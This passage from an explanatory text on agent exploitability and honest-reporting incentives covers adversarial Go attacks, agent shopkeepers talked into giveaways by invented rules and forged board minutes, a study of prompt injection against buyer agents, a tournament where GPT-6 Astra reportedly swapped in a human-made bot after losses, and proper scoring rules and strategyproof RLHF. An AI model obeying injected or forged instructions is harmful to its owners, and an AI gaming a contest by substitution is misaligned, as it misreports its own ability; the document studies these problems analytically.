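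The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's design made rings hard to recognise. Ring attacks also beat a professional-level program built on the new type. This makes self-play a more likely cause of the weakness but doesn't prove that it is the cause.

The defences helped somewhat. Attackers won less often when the defended programs searched further ahead, and Tseng and colleagues think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But attacking still took much less computing power than defending. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim. The researchers suggest judging a program partly by how much computing power it takes to beat it, since an exploit that takes years to find is less worrying than one that takes a week, even if both win equally often.

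### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in 2025, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 instructed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and talked on Slack with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, stocked the shelves.

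Customers talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and others used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

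Some of the shop's losses were plain mistakes. Claudius passed up $100 for six cans of a drink that cost $15 online. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking costs. The discounts, however, came from customers deliberately exploiting Claudius's eagerness to please, which Anthropic attributes to its training as a helpful assistant. In a shop, that eagerness is directed at customers, whose interests can conflict with the owner's.

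The *Wall Street Journal* tried the same kind of shop in its newsroom for three weeks in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the agent followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but did so less reliably after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for a day. When a colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it set all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, along with a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt, although the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

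### A later version with stronger rules

Anthropic also sent the newsroom an improved version, based on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to supervise Claudius. For a while the agents refused to cut prices. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet history forged a company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all selling for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

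Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its conversation history had grown so long. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers the public.

The same changes worked better in Anthropic's own offices, where the shop's weekly losses largely stopped. The December report on the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It could always see what it had paid for an item and could collect payment before placing an order.

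The chief executive, Seymour Cash, seems to have contributed much less. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so the two shared many blind spots, as two AI judges from one company can.

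It's hard to tell how much any single change helped, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. One claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the chief executive with appointing one and announced that a member of staff now ran the business.

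The procedures that worked relied on facts customers couldn't alter, such as what the shop had paid for an item. The forged minutes got past them because they appeared to come from people with the authority to change the rules. An owner could prevent this by having the agent accept new rules only through a channel that customers can't write to, so the agent wouldn't have to judge whether a document was genuine.

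### Agents that buy from other agents

Businesses may also use agents to sell to customers' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

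$$\text{utility} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price}$$

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. For example, if a meal costs $11 on average, a customer who requires outdoor seating gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant that has it, but loses $10 by paying the same price at one that doesn't.

To test manipulation, the researchers had some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about competitors. Others used prompt injection, either simply ordering agents to choose the business or adding a made-up emergency involving its rivals. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

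| Model acting for customers | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect from any tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Usually fewer than one payment in three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar, but 1.6 payments under the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Prompt injection often captured every payment; ordinary persuasion also worked |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | As GPT-4o, and particularly vulnerable to fake awards and reviews |

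A business could also gain an advantage without lying by making its offer first, because every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. The models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 did best, but in the contractor market it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted all the false claims, chose the first offer every time in some conditions.

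A customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equal offers, but if a later offer would have been better, a business can exploit the habit by replying faster instead of improving its food or lowering its prices. This habit may also explain why agents made worse purchases when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and accepted early offers from them. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings.

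### A borrowed bot in a StarCraft tournament

An AI agent facing strong opponents can also exploit the contest itself. In StarSkirmish, a fan-made tournament, each language model gets an hour to write a bot, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra competed against Claude Opus and bots written by people. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that after a run of losses, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-made bots, and used it in place of its own.

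The tournament uses a model's results as a proxy for how well it can write a bot. Stardust's victories would have measured the skill of Bruce Nielsen, who created it in 2020, so the swap was gaming whether or not a rule forbade it. The swap followed the losses, but that doesn't establish that the model "got frustrated", as one viewer wrote.

The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored GPT-6 Astra's earlier code and let it continue. A few hours later he said it could now beat top-tier bots. This suggests that the model could write a strong bot itself, but if it still had access to what it had read of Stardust's code, restoring its own code wouldn't have removed the whole advantage.

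### Does greater capability protect an agent?

More capable agents are usually harder to exploit with simple tricks. In the simulated market, GPT-4o and the two small open models were much easier to manipulate than Sonnet 4.5. KataGo lost less often when it searched further ahead. The newsroom's first shop stopped charging because somebody cited an invented rule, but the second kept charging until a reporter forged board minutes. Many customers who would ask for a discount wouldn't forge documents to get one.

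Most of these comparisons involve differences other than capability. The models in the market differed in training as well as size, and some developers may have trained theirs specifically to resist prompt injection. The KataGo result is cleaner because the researchers could change the amount of search and leave everything else the same. It is also the best evidence that capability alone doesn't prevent exploitation, since a program far stronger than any human lost most of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

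A player's capability is judged by its results against the opponents it usually meets, while its exploitability depends on how it would do against the opponent best able to beat it. Practice against ordinary opponents can therefore improve a player's usual results and leave its exploitability almost unchanged.

In the market, Sonnet 4.5 resisted false claims that the researchers had written in advance, but in the newsroom it gave away the stock to a reporter who could see what had failed and try something else. The two settings differ in other ways, including the shop's weaker safeguards, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it fits the Go results, where each defended program beat the adversaries it had trained against and lost to new ones. A marketplace experiment in which sellers could revise their tactics after every failure would be a much better test of the newest models.

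A more capable agent can also lose more in each successful attack, because owners trust capable agents with more money and more decisions. Suppose a better model cuts an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1%, and the owner then raises the agent's spending limit from $100 to $5,000. If a successful attacker takes the full limit, the expected loss per attempt rises from $10 to $50.

More capable agents therefore seem to resist the easy forms of exploitation but remain open to ones that take more effort, which may still be worthwhile when more money is at stake. Owners can limit the damage with fixed rules that the agent cannot change. The rule against early passing stopped that trick completely and barely weakened KataGo, but it did not stop attacks that use rings of stones. Similarly, a minimum price built into a shop's checkout would prevent a forged document from making goods free,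 but it would also prevent the shop from selling old stock below that price when doing so made sense.

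## Scoring and voting rules that reward honesty

An organisation that wants information from people can sometimes choose a rule that makes honest reporting each person's best option. This can work better than a blunt safeguard such as a shop's minimum price. The oldest examples come from weather forecasting.

### Scoring a forecast of 70%

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system". Working out how a forecast would affect the score was often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be penalised by the square of their error.

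Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $p$ and reports $q$. The error is $1-q$ if it rains and $q$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when $q=p$. Honesty therefore gives the lowest expected penalty, whatever the forecaster believes. This isn't true of the absolute error, which looks just as reasonable. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the two penalties compare like this:

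| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When forecasts are scored by absolute error, a forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that absolute error rewards reporting the median outcome. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the median is 1 whenever rain is more likely than not.

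A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a general recipe for such rules. If a forecaster reports a chance of rain, the expected penalty for any fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the true chance, $p$. With squared error, the line for a report of 70% touches the curve $p(1-p)$, which is the expected penalty for honest reports, at 70% and lies above it everywhere else. Any other curve that bends the same way throughout produces another strictly proper rule. One of them is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

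Proper rules also reward knowledge. Brier scored ten real rain forecasts from a period when it rained three times. He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every penalty, and the forecasts' average penalty was 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

However, the incentive is weak when the reported probability is close to the forecaster's true belief. Reporting 75% instead of 70% adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, so a forecaster who gets more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine may still exaggerate. A strictly proper rule can also fail if it doesn't fit the data. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 machine-learning challenge in which entrants forecast numbers by submitting probability curves, and the logarithmic score rewarded a curve's height at the true value. When only certain values were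 possible, entrants could improve their scores by putting artificially tall spikes on those values.

### Contests with one winner

Most forecasting contests rank people by a proper score and give prizes only to those at the top, so people try to outscore each other rather than maximize their expected score. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

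Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball results, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and the outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With $n$ forecasters and scores between 0 and 1,

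$$\text{chance of winning} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\,\big(\text{own score} - \text{average score of the others}\big)$$

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

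As those figures also show, the drawback is that the prize goes almost at random. No one's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 would win at most one time in 50. A better version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as they believe the events are independent.

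The harm from dishonest entries is clearer when an organiser wants to hire the best forecaster, or to know how sure each one is, than when the organiser only wants a good combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones, although better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

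The derivation for squared error treats $p$ as fixed. A public forecast can change it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. In the example, if the AI reports a probability $q$, the true probability becomes

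$$f(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9)$$

Only three reports, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the chance of a run that they produce. These are the honest reports, but an AI that minimises its expected squared error won't choose any of them. The expected penalty is 0.09 for reporting 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for reporting 60%. If the AI instead reports that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate and likely to ruin the bank.

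Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of ways in which a forecast might influence events, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest unless it is an extreme one such as 0% or 100%. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a designer can find a proper rule that brings the best report as close to honesty as desired. But the stakes then vary so widely that an expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

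The developer can avoid the problem with a different kind of training, which adjusts each forecast towards what happened but treats the outcome as given, so the system gets no credit for having changed it. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a self-fulfilling forecast. This might still be the 90% chance of a run, since the starting point determines which such forecast the system reaches.

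The same difficulty arises when an AI model reports its confidence in its answers. Suppose a developer scores only the reported confidence, by squared error. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.21. If it deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence, it has no penalty. Giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error removes this incentive. An honest model with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$.

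### Forecasters who collude

A proper score discourages dishonesty by one person, but not necessarily by a group that shares its rewards. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three experts who believe the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Each expert's reward is 1 minus the squared error of their forecast.

| Reports | Total reward if it rains | Total reward if it doesn't |
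|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50% and 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| 60% from all three | 2.52 | 1.92 |

If the experts all report 60%, their average, together they gain 0.14 whatever the weather, and they can divide it so that each of them is better off. Whoever pays them then can't tell that they disagreed, or which of them to trust next time. Every strictly proper scoring rule has this weakness if it pays each expert separately and the experts disagree.

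Neyman and Roughgarden found a way to prevent guaranteed gains from collusion, though not all collusion, by making each expert's pay depend on the others' reports too. Each expert gets a proper score for their own report, minus a multiple of the score that the others' average would have earned, plus a smaller adjustment. A group's total reward then depends only on its average report, and changing that average loses money in at least one outcome. The method also makes pay depend heavily on other people. With ten experts, the others' score counts 81 times as much as the expert's own.

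### Questions without an observable answer

All these scores need an outcome, but it can arrive late. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies drivers who judge which of two AI-written traffic reports is right. The platform later checks their judgments against road sensors and gives more weight to accurate drivers. Under this rule, drivers have no reason to misreport, and the platform's average loss compared with relying on the most accurate driver shrinks towards zero over time.

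No sensor can measure whether a chatbot's reply was tactful. A company could pay two raters whenever they agree, but this can punish honesty. Suppose 10% of replies are tactless and each rater independently judges a reply correctly 80% of the time. Because tactless replies are rare and her own judgement may be wrong, a rater who finds a reply tactless should expect the other to say so only 38% of the time, so she earns more on average by calling it tactful.

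*Peer prediction* fixes this with a proper scoring rule. The company converts each rater's verdict into a forecast of what the other rater will say. "Tactless" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "tactless" with 38% probability, and "tactful" lowers that probability to 22%. The rater who found the reply tactless believes the probability is 38%, so reporting her real opinion gives her the best expected score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists such methods among the ways to pay for truthful opinions when there is no answer to check. A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

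The weakness of peer prediction is that honesty is a rater's best strategy only if the other raters are honest. If every other rater calls everything tactful, the forecast of 22% scores better than the forecast of 38%, so a rater does best by doing the same. The company also has to know the 10% and 80% figures, or have good estimates of them.

### Voting on three options

Raters also disagree because they want different things, and then there is no true answer to predict. A developer who trains one model for all of them has to combine their preferences, as an election does. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings. It has these conditions:

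- The rule doesn't use chance.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- At least three options can win.

Under these conditions, either one particular voter's favourite always wins, or there are situations in which a voter gets a better result by misreporting.

Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C. An answer gets a point each time a rater places it above another answer, and ties go to the earlier letter. Two raters prefer B, then A, then C. The third prefers A, then C, then B. A and B get four points each, so A wins the tie. If one of the first two raters pretends to like A least, A drops to three points and B wins. That rater gets her favourite, but the developer's data now falsely shows that she prefers C to A.

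This points system is the Borda count. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), ordinary RLHF implicitly combines raters' preferences in much the same way when those preferences differ for reasons that aren't in the reward model's input, so raters can gain by misreporting.

The theorem doesn't show that such opportunities are common, or that voters know enough to use them. Voting methods that fall outside its conditions can also avoid the problem. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Drawing one voter at random and adopting that person's favourite also works, though the result then depends heavily on chance.

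A third way is to limit the preferences that voters can have. Suppose five people want a chatbot's answers to be 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words long, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. If the developer uses the average, 200, the person who wants 400 can raise it to 320 by asking for 1,000. If the developer uses the median, 150, nobody can gain. People who want longer answers are above the median, so asking for more doesn't move it, and asking for less than 150 could only lower it.

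A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant gains by misreporting, but someone who participates several times can still manipulate it. If the person who wants 400 words opens two more accounts, the median rises to 300. So a company that learns from users' ratings still needs to limit fake accounts.

### What one strategic rater can do to RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to raters who want to influence the final model. Each rater compares a fixed set of answers, and the developer wants the model that is best for the raters on average. Let $J_i$ be the model's value to rater $i$, $D_i^{*}$ the rater's honest comparisons, $\tilde D_i$ any others the rater might submit, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's. A training method $\hat\pi$ is strategyproof if, on average over the randomness in raters' choices,

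$$J_i\big(\hat\pi(D_i^{*},D_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; J_i\big(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i})\big)$$

for every rater, whatever the others submit.

Standard methods fail this test. In an example adapted from the paper, rater 1 values only brevity and rater 2 values only examples. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on examples. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the model learns to give A. Suppose rater 1 instead chooses as if she disliked examples as much as she likes brevity. Her invented dislike cancels rater 2's real liking, so B appears better. Rater 1's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. A similar lie defeats a method designed to protect the worst-off rater.

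The harm can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one answer is excellent for everyone except one rater, who gets nothing from it. That rater slightly prefers another answer, which is useless to everyone else but has a lot of some feature nobody cares about. By pretending to care intensely about that feature, the rater gets that answer chosen, and the group loses almost all the benefit. This is a worst case, in which the invented preference is as strong as everyone else's real preferences combined. But raters can easily exaggerate, because reward models infer the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses.

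### The price of full strategyproofness

Without further assumptions, a fully strategyproof method can be just as bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any such method sometimes achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to randomized rules.

A rule that always follows one rater can pick an answer worth far less to the group than another. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but the rule picks an answer worth about 1. Choosing the rater by lottery makes the rule fairer but doesn't improve the total.

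Their compromise takes medians instead of averages, and works in four steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight that person puts on each feature of an answer.
2. Work out a margin of error for each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
4. Train the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. When the developer has to estimate the weights, a small incentive to lie remains, because an error can change which way a median points. The limit on what a rater can gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

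The method depends on strong assumptions. The value of an answer to each rater must be a weighted sum of known features. The comparisons must cover the whole range of ways the model might behave. The model must also be able to combine the features freely, which it could not do in the example with answers A and B, where more brevity meant fewer examples. Real answers involve many such trade-offs.

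Under these assumptions, the model turns each feature up as far as it can if the median weight is positive, and down if it is negative. This is effectively a majority vote on each feature, and exaggerating has no effect because the vote ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike humour (a weight of −0.1) and 40% love it (a weight of 1). The average weight is 0.34, so humour would benefit the group, but the median is −0.1, so the model avoids it. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that their method approaches the best possible model as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median as close to the average when there are many raters, which is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically but fails in a case like this one.

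In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) avoid the need to combine features freely by holding a separate two-option vote on each decision the model will face. They set aside the problem of estimating preferences and show that such votes are strategyproof, as is following a randomly drawn rater. Here too, each vote records only which option a person prefers, so a small benefit to many people can outweigh a large loss to a few.

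For factual questions, a median has a different drawback. Hao and Duan prove that in their traffic example, the median's average loss doesn't shrink over time, because the median never gives extra weight to the drivers who are usually right.

### Honest reports of the wrong thing

These rules work best for a well-defined quantity that somebody will observe and that the person reporting it can't change. A company that wants to know whether its new data centre will open on time can ask its engineers for probabilities, pay each of them according to a proper scoring rule, and have good reason to believe the answers. Audits and penalties could discourage lying too, but a proper scoring rule doesn't require anyone to prove what an engineer believed.

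Honest reporting doesn't help if the quantity being forecast is a poor proxy. An honest forecaster working from the hospital records that showed billing codes instead of strokes would do best to report the chance of a billing code. Language models are a larger example. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that developers train them on the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. This score rewards an accurate probability for the next piece of text. If 60% of the texts that answer some question repeat a popular myth, the best-scoring model gives the myth a probability of 60%, however sure scientists are that it is false.

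Voting rules have the same limit. The people who put hearts on the replies of Meta's chatbot were sincere, and the model still learned to say goodbye for no reason. A strategyproof rule would not have helped, because it only removes the incentive to lie. Meta would have needed to ask them a better question, such as whether the reply had helped.
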